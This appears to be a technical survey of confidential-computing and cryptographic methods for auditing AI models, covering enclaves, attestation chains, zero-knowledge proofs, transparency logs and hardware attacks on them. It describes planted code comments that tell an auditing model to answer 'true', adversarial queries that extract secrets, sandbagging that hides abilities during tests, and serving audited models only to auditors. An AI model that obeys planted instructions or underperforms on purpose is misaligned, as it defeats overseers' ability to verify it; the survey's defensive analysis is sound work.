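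The most practical solution is for the parties to load copies of software packages, reference pages and practice servers into the enclave before the run, and to list the connections between them in the manifest. This suits exercises with a fixed target. It takes a lot of work and memory, and the model may detect that its surroundings are artificial. It can't work for tests that depend on live websites or real people.

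If a test must have a network connection, the parties should first ask which secret is at stake. A strict limit on traffic would keep the weights of our 8-billion-parameter model from leaving, since sending them out at 1,200 bits per request would take about 27 million requests, but it wouldn't protect the answer key, which fits in one request. An evaluator willing to use public tasks could allow limited network access without much danger to the weights, but an evaluator with secret tasks should probably insist on a sealed enclave. The Hugging Face incident is another reason to prefer sealed tests, because a model without a connection can't attack anyone outside.

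### Language models that read secret files

Some audit questions require reading a developer's secret files rather than testing its model. A regulator may want to know whether the developer trained on a benchmark, or whether its code contains a safeguard it has described in public. A human auditor who reads the files will remember what was in them. A language model in an enclave could read them and answer the question, and the enclave would then delete everything.

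*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) calls this a trusted capable model environment. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the input and output. For the two millionaires, the inputs would be two whole numbers and the only permitted outputs would be "first" and "second". The model keeps nothing between uses and has no other connection to the outside. Shumailov and colleagues admit that the guarantees are heuristic and weaker than those of cryptography, because they depend on the model being capable and trustworthy. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one application, in which a model inspects a company's private code for vulnerabilities and backdoors and releases only a reputation score.

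The most detailed test of a reader that gives only short answers comes from Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*. It uses three programs. The verifier breaks a broad question into small ones, the auditor reads the files inside an enclave, and the prover serves those files on behalf of their owner. An audit goes as follows:

1. The prover hashes every file, which fixes the collection, and sets a budget, such as 40 questions with up to 50 file requests each.
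2. The verifier checks the enclave's attestation and sends a question.
3. The auditor lists, searches and reads files until it reaches an answer. It and the prover both sign a running hash of everything they exchange.
4. A filter lets through only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".
5. The verifier chooses its next question, and combines the answers into a conclusion at the end.

Each answer chosen from four options carries at most 2 bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. Rowstron argues that this makes it infeasible to reconstruct a 256-bit cryptographic key. That is true of a single session, but four sessions could reveal enough bits to reconstruct the whole key. The limit therefore has to apply to all of a verifier's sessions combined. Even 80 bits is enough to reveal a short password.

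### What the tests found

Rowstron tried the system on 21 published computer science papers and their code, treated as secret for the test. Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. The verifier asked whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. Of the 42 answers, 37 were yes, and Rowstron investigated the other five and judged them correct. When the verifier received a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 answers were no. In an audit of its own code, the system found that a limit on questions described in the draft paper had not yet been implemented.

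Three other questions were about the code alone: whether it was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Swapping the paper should not have changed these answers, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron reports less than 20%, which is right only if the total includes the 42 answers that were supposed to change. The system seems fairly reliable at matching code to a description but much less reliable at judging quality, and questions such as "is this safeguard adequate?" are closer to judging quality.

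A coding tool with full access to the files disagreed with 11 of the original 105 answers. In one case, the system had described a project as complete although its source files were empty shells. The tool belonged to the same model family as the auditor, so both may have made some of the same mistakes, which this comparison could not reveal.

The experiment provides little evidence about secrecy. Rowstron's computer had no suitable enclave hardware, so he emulated the enclave. He also used a remote Gemini model to read the files, which in real use would show parts of the secret files to the company that runs the model. The design allows a smaller model to run entirely inside the enclave, but the evaluation didn't test one.

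### Readers that write full sentences

A one-word answer gives the verifier no reason for the verdict, but letting the model explain itself can leak secrets. Duddu and He tested three models that answer in free text, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on real enclave hardware with an H100. The models read documents in which certain names, places and dates were secret. Without extra protection, between 49% and 100% of the adversarial queries extracted a secret word for word.

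They then trained the models to resist such queries and added a second model that checked each answer and rewrote any that leaked a secret. After this, at most 4% of adversarial queries succeeded, as did at most 5% of queries that asked for a secret indirectly, for instance by having the model spell it out. Writing an answer took 2 to 3 seconds, checking it took 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it took another 29.4 seconds.

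The true leakage is probably higher. The same model filtered the answers and checked them for paraphrased leaks, so it may have missed the same things twice. The count also covered only secrets that an automatic tool had found in the documents, which is why Duddu and He call their figures a lower bound. Even at 4%, an attacker who could ask a thousand questions would succeed about 40 times. A filter that permits only four answers is much cruder, but its limit holds even if the model behind it is completely fooled.

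### Planted instructions and appeals

The owner of the files can try to fool the auditing model too. A comment in the code might tell it to ignore errors and answer "true". Rowstron concedes that the system can't prevent this, because the model has to read the files to audit them. He relies on deterrence instead. The owner has to plant the instruction before the audit starts, and the owner's signature on the running hash ties them to the file that contained it.

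This deterrent is weaker than it sounds, because the owner keeps the files and holds the key to the encrypted full record of the auditor's reasoning. The verifier sees only the answers, so it would need a court or regulator to force the owner to decrypt the record. The hashes also don't show that the owner supplied all the relevant files, or that the code it supplied is the code it uses.

Choosing a different model replaces one risk with another. If the weights are public, both sides can inspect the model, but the owner of the files can also practise on its own copy until a planted instruction works, as Shumailov and colleagues warn. If the weights are private, practising is harder, but the other side has to trust the company that made the model. That company could have trained it to give a false alarm whenever it sees a particular trade secret, which would leak the secret through an ordinary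 yes-or-no answer. A vote among five models from unrelated companies would make this harder, since three of the companies would have to collude.

An open-source prototype called an auditor in a box takes the public route. It runs an open model in a real enclave, and both parties sign a plan that lists the inputs, every prompt and program, and the permitted output, which can be as small as one bit. Its developers have run example plans from start to finish, but these runs don't show how often the model is right. A company that the model has wrongly flagged can appeal by submitting further evidence to the enclave under prompts that both sides have signed. A public ledger records each appeal and whether it succeeded. An honest company should need only an occasional correction, while a company searching for wording that gets past the model would leave a long list of failed appeals.

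## How outsiders can check the result

Regulators and customers usually need to check a model's score after the enclave has shut down. The developer and the evaluator could send the running enclave a fresh random number and check the chip's response before releasing their keys. Outsiders can't do this after the shutdown, so they need a record they can verify later.

*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) uses a signature to link a result to the enclave that produced it. The enclave generates a key pair, and the chip's report includes a hash of the public key. At the end of the run, the enclave signs the result with the private key. Anyone who has the report, the public key and the signed result can then confirm that the result came from an enclave running particular software.

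### From the test to the user

*Attestable Audits*, the design that publishes benchmark results in a public registry, covers the whole path from the developer's model to the customer's reply. It uses three enclaves in turn:

1. Prepare. The developer sends its encrypted model $M$ to the first enclave, which makes a smaller version $M_q$ by storing each weight with fewer bits. The enclave hashes both versions and signs a statement that links them. Developers can skip this step if the full model fits in the audit enclave.
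2. Audit. The developer sends $M_q$ to the second enclave, and the evaluator sends its test code $AC$ and test data $AD$. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and releases one combined result, $R$.
3. Serve. The third enclave downloads the earlier attestations and loads the developer's model only if the hash matches. It then answers users' prompts and attaches an attestation to each reply.

If $p$ is a user's prompt and $x$ is the reply, the three attestations make these links:

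$$\begin{aligned} A_1 &: H(M) \to H(M_q) \\ A_2 &: H(M_q),\ H(AC + AD) \to R \\ A_3 &: H(M),\ p \to x,\ R \end{aligned}$$

The first two go into a public log, where the user can look them up. If the model gives a dangerous reply, the user can take $A_3$ to a regulator as evidence that the reply came from a model with a good score.

In the second step of the published pseudocode, the enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, $R$, which it publishes separately. This is probably a slip, since the text describes $R$ as part of the attestation. But if someone implemented the pseudocode literally, a genuine attestation could accompany any score. A regulator should therefore check that the signed data include the score.

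The design also lets a user talk to the full model $M$ when the score belongs to the smaller $M_q$. The first attestation shows that $M_q$ was made from $M$, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, a 4-bit model in the enclave scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the 16-bit version on a graphics processor scored 58.9%. The two runs also allowed the model different amounts of text, so the smaller weights may not explain the whole difference. On a test of dangerous abilities, a gap in this direction would make the full model look safer than it is.

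### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B in an AWS Nitro Enclave, which has no graphics processor. It gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Same processor type without an enclave, 4 cores | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
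| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

On these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the graphics processor. *Attestable Audits* gives the ratio as 21.7, but that is for the unprotected processor. The protection caused little of the slowdown, since the enclave was only 10% slower than the unprotected machine with the same number of cores. The enclave cost about twice as much per token as the unprotected machine because it needed a larger machine.

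A test of this size would be affordable but slow to run in the enclave. If each of our evaluator's thousand prompts got a 500-token reply, the test would cost about $29 and take more than three days, compared with 41 minutes on the graphics processor. A large model wouldn't fit in the enclave.

Newer hardware has mostly removed this obstacle. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports less than 11% overhead for common operations when attesting properties of language models and datasets on an Intel TDX machine with an H100 graphics processor. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, reports 33–38% overhead in a test by the policy group Pour Demain. The test ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s, with extra code to record the model's internal activations. Tinfoil supplied the platform, so an independent measurement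 would be useful, but the reported overhead is far smaller than a hundredfold slowdown.

### Building audits from reusable steps

Earlier systems used a separate protocol for each kind of audit, and outsiders had to work out each time whether the attestations together supported the result. *Cove* (2026) proposes combining attested computations into multi-party workflows with reusable stages.

In the three steps above, composition relies on the hash of $M_q$, which is an output of the first step and an input to the second. An outsider can therefore connect the two attestations without seeing the model. An evaluator with a different test could keep the first and last steps and replace the middle one. A regulator who had already reviewed those two would then have much less to read.

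*Cove* includes three example workflows: serving a model with attested capabilities, running a confidential benchmark, and letting two parties verify each other's capabilities. Its open-source code runs the confidential benchmark from start to finish on Intel TDX, through Phala's cloud. Reusing a step across audits is risky because a flaw in it would affect all of them.

*CACTEE* is more general and certifies properties of secret datasets, models and software. The owner uploads the secret asset with public code that computes some property of it. The service runs this code without network access and issues a certificate with hashes of the code, the inputs and the outputs. A certificate can also contain the certificates of its inputs, so a model's certificate could include the one for its training data.

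Akkus and Rimac demonstrated the service on twelve public assets that stood in for secret ones. Running a science benchmark on a model with 135 million parameters took 65 minutes. Counting the licences and comment languages in 6.2 gigabytes of source code took almost three hours. The certificate also records where the computation ran and an estimate of the energy it used. Nobody could find out either of these later by repeating the computation.

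The service is better suited to answering a regulator's questions about a developer's own files than to running a double-blind test. A single owner uploads all the inputs, so an evaluator would have to give its private prompts to the developer. The code that computes the property must also be public. Akkus and Rimac assume that the owner and the company running the service don't collude.

### Is the public getting the audited model?

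An attested score is of little use to customers if the developer tests one model and sells another. To rule this out with $A_3$, the developer has to serve the public from enclaves.

Some companies already sell attested inference. Cohere supplies a program that runs on the customer's side and encrypts the customer's prompt only if the server's measurements match an approved policy. Producing and checking a separate attestation for each reply takes little time. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), an enclave took 98 milliseconds to produce one, and the user's machine took 5 milliseconds to check it.

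Customers of a service that offers attestation may still not know exactly what code it runs. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, tested the AI service Venice with a program he had written. The chain of attestations was valid as far as he could follow it. However, the gateway that decrypted his prompts built its software each time it booted, using files kept from earlier builds, so the measurement didn't identify the exact code. A customer can therefore verify that the gateway is a genuine enclave but can't compare its program with a reviewed version.

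A dishonest developer could also serve the audited model only to those who check. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) considers a provider that answers an auditor's probes from the advertised model while serving a different one to users. The best protection is probably client software that checks every reply by default, so the developer can't tell which customers would otherwise have bothered to check.

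Developers may object that even a small improvement needs another audit, because any change to the weights changes the hash. Jin, Duan and colleagues avoid this by attesting only a public guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's replies. The developer can then keep the agent private and change it freely. Running the agent's software and the guardrail's in an enclave made responses 34% slower on average. This figure excludes any slowdown from protecting the language models, which ran on outside servers. However, the customer is relying on the guardrail alone, and the safety filter in the experiment caught only 54% of unsafe content. Since the filter is public, a malicious developer can also practise getting past it. Jin, Duan and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the method as proof of safety.

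### Mathematical proofs instead of chips

A developer that serves customers from ordinary machines could attach a zero-knowledge proof to its replies. Anyone can use the proof to check that a stated computation produced a stated result, without seeing the secret inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. It then rewrites the model's computation as a large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. Most of these equations come from matrix multiplication, where each entry of the result is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck lets the verifier confirm a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds.

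Such a proof takes seconds at most to check but is slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system that needs 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving a thousand such passes would take about nine days.

Estimates of how long it takes to prove a long reply vary widely. *DiFR* (2025) cites 18 days for 2,000 tokens, but this assumes a separate proof for every token. Newer systems prove a whole reply at once, and one proves 86 to 174 tokens a minute on models with fewer than 300 million parameters. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer also avoids repeating some of the work by committing to the released weights once and reusing that commitment in later audits.

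Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. If the claim is true, it removes most of the objection on cost. But it comes from the company's own blog without peer review, and is so much better than the other results that others should reproduce it before a regulator relies on it.

These proofs don't require outsiders to trust a chipmaker, but outsiders still have to trust that the equations describe the model. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, had to convert a small model, TinyLlama, to simpler arithmetic before they could prove anything about it. The converted model picked the same next token as the original at about 85% of positions. A valid proof would therefore apply to a close approximation of the model that the developer normally runs.

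### Checking random pieces

Proving every step may be unnecessary if the developer can't predict which steps an outsider will check. In commit-and-sample auditing, the developer records the intermediate values of a run and commits to them. The outsider then picks a few of these values at random, and the developer must show that each one follows from the value before it.

Suppose a run has $N$ pieces that might be picked, $b$ of them are false, and the outsider checks $s$. The chance of catching at least one false piece is

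$$p = 1 - \binom{N-b}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s}$$

Lim and Yong split a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces. They always proved the two that contain the prompt and the answer, plus three of the other 161. If one of those 161 was false, the chance $p$ of catching it was 3 in 161, or 1.9%. After $k$ separate audits the chance rises to $1-(1-p)^k$, so it takes 160 audits to reach 95%. At 1,259 seconds per proof, the 160 proofs would take 56 hours. Sampling is much better at catching a developer who cheats all the time than one who alters a single important reply.

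The outsider must choose the sample after the developer has committed to its records. If those records determine the sample, the developer can fabricate a value, see which pieces are selected, and try again until the sample misses the false ones. Each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. They want the auditor or a public source of random numbers to determine the sample instead.

Lighter cryptographic checks are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a run of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof. But the outsider receives a sample of the model's weights and activations, so every audit reveals a small part of the model. A developer would surely want to limit the number of audits, much as a query budget protects the evaluator's test.

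*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this leak by combining sampling with an enclave. The developer runs the model on ordinary hardware and saves the intermediate values. An enclave later recomputes a sample of them and releases only whether the results match the saved values. The enclave holds only a few layers at a time, so an ordinary processor with enclave support can check even a very large model.

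| Method | Reported cost | What an outsider must trust | What the check reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything in an enclave | Under 11% extra on an H100 | The chipmaker and the enclave's software | The agreed output |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 803 seconds for one pass of a 13B model | The cryptography and the conversion of the model | The claimed result |
| Open random pieces | Milliseconds for a 7B model | That the developer couldn't predict the sample | Some weights and activations |
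| Recompute random pieces in an enclave | 14–83% extra | The chipmaker, and that the developer couldn't predict the sample | Whether the pieces match |

(The last cost comes from *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*.)

Only the first method keeps the evaluator's prompts from the developer. In the other three, the developer runs the model and so has to read every prompt. Neither proofs nor sampling can therefore replace the enclave in a double-blind test. Proofs and sampling are more useful after the test, for checking that the developer still serves the model whose hash is in the audit record.

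*IMMACULATE* (2026) lets an auditor check whether a developer is serving the model it claims to serve. The developer publishes a hash of that model, and the auditor sends queries that look like an ordinary customer's. The developer logs about a kilobyte per token and must later prove how its replies compare with those of the hashed model. Since the developer doesn't know which queries come from the auditor, it can't use the right model only for audits.

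A failed check needs an investigation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a hash mismatch may come from cheating, a flipped bit in memory or a mistake in the checking software, and the auditor can't tell which from the mismatch alone. A regulator should decide in advance how many repeated failures count as a breach.

### What a valid record can't show

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system that lets rejected applicants confirm that a funding agency used the model and scoring rules it had declared. Applicants can't use the system to confirm that the model made a good decision.

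A safety score depends on how the test is graded. In the prototype of *Attestable Audits*, the enclave's score on general knowledge rises from 51.4% to 57.4% if the grader leaves out replies that it couldn't parse, and an enclave would sign either figure. A regulator who sees only the hash of the test code can't tell which grading rule the evaluator chose or whether the questions were any good, so somebody the regulator trusts has to read the test.

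An attestation also can't show whether a model underperformed on purpose, because the enclave would record a deliberate failure the same way as any other. Attested serving helps a little, but only once the model is in public use. If the model then uses an ability it hid during the test, the user's attestation would tie that reply to the audited weights. To find the ability before release, the evaluator would need better methods, such as studying the model's activations, and the developer would have to agree to them.

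Finally, a developer can submit the wrong model. It might remove a dangerous ability from one copy, have that copy tested and sell the original. The hash identifies the weights that the enclave loaded, but as Lim and Yong note, it doesn't connect them to a product name. Unless the developer attests which model it serves, the regulator has only the developer's statement that the hash belongs to the product. That statement is still worth demanding, because a false one is easier to punish than a vague assurance that the company tested its model.

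### What the log should publish

Honest records can also mislead outsiders if the developer chooses which ones they see, as with the 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena. A transparency log, a public list where entries can be added but not removed, can prevent this if the parties log each run both before and after it. An abandoned test would then leave an opening entry with no result.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes how such a log exposes tampering. Each new entry includes a cryptographic commitment to the earlier ones, so altering an old entry invalidates everything after it. Many logs use a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until one hash remains at the top. To prove that an entry is among a million others, its owner needs only about 20 hashes. Outsiders should also compare the top hash with each other, since a dishonest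 operator could show them different logs.

Publishing a record of every test may do harm. A record of a test on an unreleased model reveals that the model exists, and a record of a government's test for a particular weapon reveals what its experts are worried about. The simplest remedy is to log only a hash of each record. A draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, specifies signed log entries for the actions of AI agents that contain a 32-byte hash instead of the record.

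A plain hash can still give the record away. If an outsider already knows the model's hash and the test, and the result is "pass" or "fail", they can hash both possibilities and see which one matches. The parties should add a long random number, called a salt, before hashing:

$$c = H(\text{salt} \,\|\, \text{record})$$

They can later open the entry by revealing the record and the salt to a regulator or a court.

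Salt hides a record's contents but not its existence. In the IETF draft, each entry also carries the signer's public key, so an observer who knows the evaluator's key could count the evaluator's tests and see when they happened. To hide the number and timing of tests, a regulator could collect the salted hashes privately and publish only the top hash of their Merkle tree, at the same time every day, whether or not anyone had run a test. The developer and the evaluator could each ask for proof that their entry was included, so the regulator couldn't drop one unnoticed.

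With this secrecy, the public can no longer count the tests or notice when one has no result. Only the regulator can, so outsiders have to rely heavily on a single institution. For most tests of models already on sale, it seems better to publish the model's hash, the name of the test and the score, and keep only the questions secret. If the test itself must stay hidden, the parties could agree beforehand on a date for opening the record, such as the day the developer releases the model.

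## When the hardware cannot be trusted

Anyone who relies on an attestation, during the run or months later, makes three assumptions: the chip keeps its signing key and the enclave's memory secret, the manufacturer certifies only keys that belong to genuine chips, and the manufacturer and the host do not collude. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed several times that a host can break the first assumption without the manufacturer's help, in one case with equipment that cost less than 50 euros.

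### The host may be the company under test

Intel and AMD built their server enclaves to withstand malicious software, including software the host controls, but don't promise protection against someone who opens the machine. This limit is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers, who rent from a large provider that guards its data centres and has little to gain from attacking any one customer.

In an audit, the host may be the developer under test, as Google was in the 2026 pilot, where it owned both the model and the cloud. Such a host has the machine, people who know how it works, plenty of time and a reason to want the evaluator's prompts. An evaluator that hosts the audit is equally well placed to extract the model's weights. Gloria Z (2026) makes the same point about treaties, where the audited party would have the chips in its own buildings. She wrote her essay, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving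 Monitoring in AI Governance*, for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI.

To issue a false certificate, a host must collude with the chip's manufacturer, which is no obstacle if the host is the manufacturer. Google designs its own AI chips and, according to Gloria Z, has mentioned enclave support for them. If Google tested Gemini on those chips in its own cloud, it could issue a false certificate without outside help. The pilot avoided this problem by using chips from Intel and NVIDIA.

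### Attacks on the memory bus

A processor exchanges data with its memory chips over a set of wires called the memory bus. In four published attacks, researchers placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, on this bus. Two of the attacks targeted the older DDR4 memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) give their costs. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describe attacks on DDR5, the memory in newer servers. SGX, in the table, is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

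| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What failed | Manufacturers' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX: secrecy and attestation keys | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP: secrecy and integrity of memory | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX: attestation keys. AMD SEV-SNP: keys inside a virtual machine | Out of scope |
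| DDRop (2026) | Brief physical access, plus control of the host's software | Under $200 | Intel TDX: control of the virtual machine, forged attestation. AMD SEV-SNP: a smaller effect | Out of scope |

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports the price of DDRop and the access it requires. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000, which made the threat easier to dismiss.

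TEE.fail is the most serious of the four for key release. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a machine that Intel rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could use an unprotected computer to sign a report containing any measurement. The report could also include the evaluator's fresh nonce and an acceptable firmware version, so it would meet every condition in the evaluator's release rule. The evaluator would then send its prompts to a machine that the developer could read. A regulator who checked the saved report a year later couldn't tell it from a genuine one.

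Chuang and colleagues' attack also got past NVIDIA's checks, without extracting a key from a GPU. They presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own machine. Attestations from two manufacturers therefore gave no more security than one, because software on the compromised machine selected which GPU report to pass on.

These attacks exploit a compromise the manufacturers made knowingly. Intel's earlier enclaves on consumer chips had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to a simpler method that always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change this on existing chips. DDRop exploits a related weakness: the processor cannot verify that the encrypted data it reads back are current.

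Intel recommends an integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the same processor generations as affected by TEE.fail, a later attack. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail, and in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* it says the same about what appears to be Battering RAM.

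### Attacks that need only software

Locking a machine in a cage doesn't stop the host from attacking it through software. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, worked every time without physical access and let the host read a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. *Mior* (2026) did the same in a different way and could also change the memory. According to The Hacker News (2026), Mior requires control of the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines) and the BIOS, which starts the server. Skyfall requires only the hypervisor but can only read data. A developer that hosts its own audit controls both the hypervisor and the BIOS.

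These flaws at least have fixes. The Hacker News says that AMD lists updates dated August for both Mior and Skyfall. AMD also released mitigations for StackWarp, an attack on the integrity of SEV-SNP machines. CISPA, a German security research centre, says StackWarp affects five generations of AMD processors.

Side channels are harder to fix. The host can't read encrypted memory, but it can observe which parts the enclave uses and when. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) uses these observations to reconstruct the prompts a user sent to a language model inside an Intel TDX machine. Before the model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a large table, and the pattern of lookups reveals the words. The tokenizer runs on the main processor, so protecting the GPU doesn't help. The attack requires no extra hardware and worked on all three generations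 of Intel server chips tested.

This is close to the worst possible leak for a double-blind evaluation, because the evaluator needs to keep the prompts secret. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) answers that programmers can prevent it by following the company's guidance on side channels. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory use looks the same for every input, and found the slowdown acceptable. But the developer usually writes the inference software, so the evaluator would have to insist on this protection and check that it was there. Sending the prompts as tokens would only partly help, because the attack also uses the next step, in which the model looks up the numbers that represent each token.

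AMD takes a similar position in *SNPeek*, its response to a toolkit for measuring such leaks on its chips. AMD says that the techniques are already known and out of scope, although newer processors have features that address some of them.

### Is auditability the biggest problem?

Gloria Z argues that the biggest problem with enclaves is that outsiders can't inspect the hardware. Users can read and rebuild open-source software, but chip designs, factories and supply chains are closed to them. The manufacturer also creates the secret keys and certifies them. Anyone who has a chip's key, or the power to certify a new one, can produce a valid report for any software without having the chip. An enclave therefore moves trust from the host to the manufacturer, and letting an official auditor into the factory would only move it to the auditor. She thinks most of the other problems have known solutions,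 given enough testing and effort.

Gloria Z wants security-critical parts to have open designs, and names OpenTitan and Caliptra as projects that already publish theirs. Open designs would let outsiders look for mistakes, but couldn't show that the factory built the published design or that nobody copied the keys. She accepts that fabrication would stay opaque for now, and calls the manufacturers' control over keys her biggest open question.

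The recent attacks only partly support her argument. StackWarp is good evidence for it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* traces the attack to an undocumented setting that the host should not have been able to change. Outsiders might have noticed the flaw years earlier if AMD had published the design.

More openness wouldn't have fixed the problem that the memory-bus attacks exposed. Intel points out that it described the limits of its memory encryption in a 2021 publication, so customers could have known that the chips offered little protection against physical attacks. They still relied on the chips in places where they distrusted the operator. They needed either stronger encryption, which would have reduced speed or capacity somewhat, or a machine that the operator couldn't physically access.

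Auditability therefore seems most important where the manufacturer might cheat, for instance under pressure from its government. In a commercial audit, a developer is much more likely to open its own server than to persuade Intel to forge a certificate, so physical access is the more urgent problem, and the parties can address it without waiting for new chips.

### Knowing where the machine is

The obvious remedy is to run the test in a data centre that neither the developer nor the evaluator controls. The evaluator then needs to know that the enclave is there, but an ordinary attestation identifies the software and not the location.

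An attacker can exploit this gap even without an interposer. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can silently divert a connection from the intended enclave to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented the attack. Sakurai (2026), however, argues in *TEE Anchor* that the stronger methods fail only if a private key leaks from the enclave, which should require a physical attack. If so, keeping the machine in a guarded building would address both problems.

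Sakurai proposes a simple way to prove where a machine belongs:

1. The organisation that guards the machines reads the unique identifier of each processor from the manufacturer's signed data.
2. It signs a certificate for each identifier and publishes the certificates.
3. Before releasing a key, the evaluator checks the attestation as usual, then checks that the processor's identifier is in one of those certificates.

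The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. It also blocks the use of a key stolen from another machine, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the other machine's identifier. A colluding manufacturer could still issue a false certificate with an approved identifier.

Intel offers a similar scheme for its chips, and AMD has one meant for cloud providers. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of machines and their locations. Its members may have to witness a machine in person, and they vote on each addition. Sakurai considers this costly, and for ordinary cloud use it probably is. But a certificate is only as trustworthy as the organisation that signs it. If Google certifies a machine in its own data centre, an evaluator testing a Google model learns only that the audited company guards the machine. Independent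 witnesses would be worth the expense in that case.

### Inspections, version floors and revocation

An inspector could open the server and look for an interposer. The device used in DDRop is a compact board that someone can install in minutes, so the machine might pass an inspection and be compromised later the same day. The inspector would have to seal the case or film it for the whole run.

A key stolen before the inspection also remains useful afterwards. If the developer has owned a chip for a year, finding no interposer on the day of the test is weak evidence that the chip's key is still secret. The neutral site should therefore buy its own machines, or reset their keys on arrival where the hardware allows it.

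Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, as in nuclear inspections. Inspectors don't have to make cheating impossible if they can detect it reliably. This makes sense for protecting a score, because the parties can discard a suspect result and repeat the test, but it is less useful to a developer whose weights have leaked.

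The most useful control against software attacks is the minimum firmware version that an owner accepts, $v_i^{\min}$ in the release rule. Owners need to know when to raise this minimum, but a public bulletin may appear long after the fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker run code on the chip's security processor. AMD considers the flaw out of scope because it requires physical access, but fixed it anyway. It released the fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025 and published the bulletin in August 2026. An owner who relied on public bulletins would have accepted vulnerable firmware for about eight months after the last fix. A body that runs many evaluations could ask manufacturers for earlier notice.

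Even the newest version may not be safe. Intel updated TDX to stop attackers from following a protected program one instruction at a time. *TDXploit* found a flaw in this defence that made the technique more accurate than it had been without the defence. Requiring a minimum version, however recent, does not stop the memory-bus attacks.

Owners can also stop accepting a chip once they learn it has been compromised. With Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that guards the machines can revoke the certificate for that chip without waiting for the manufacturer. But if someone copies a key undetected, nobody will know to revoke it.

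### Chips from several vendors

The parties can also reduce their reliance on one manufacturer by running the same test on two or more platforms and accepting the score only if the results agree. A cheat would then have to break every platform. The chips may round numbers differently, so the parties should decide beforehand how far apart honest scores can be.

The difficulty is that each platform needs the weights and the prompts. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that the host can break any one platform, and that failures on the $m$ platforms are independent. Then

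$$P(\text{false score}) = q^m \qquad P(\text{leak}) = 1-(1-q)^m$$

If $q$ is, say, 10%, adding a second platform cuts the chance of a false score from 10% to 1% but raises the chance of a leak from 10% to 19%. With three platforms, the figures are 0.1% and 27%. A regulator who cares mainly about the score might want three platforms, while a developer would want its weights on only one. The parties could repeat only part of the test on the second platform, which would expose fewer prompts, but that platform would still need all of the weights.

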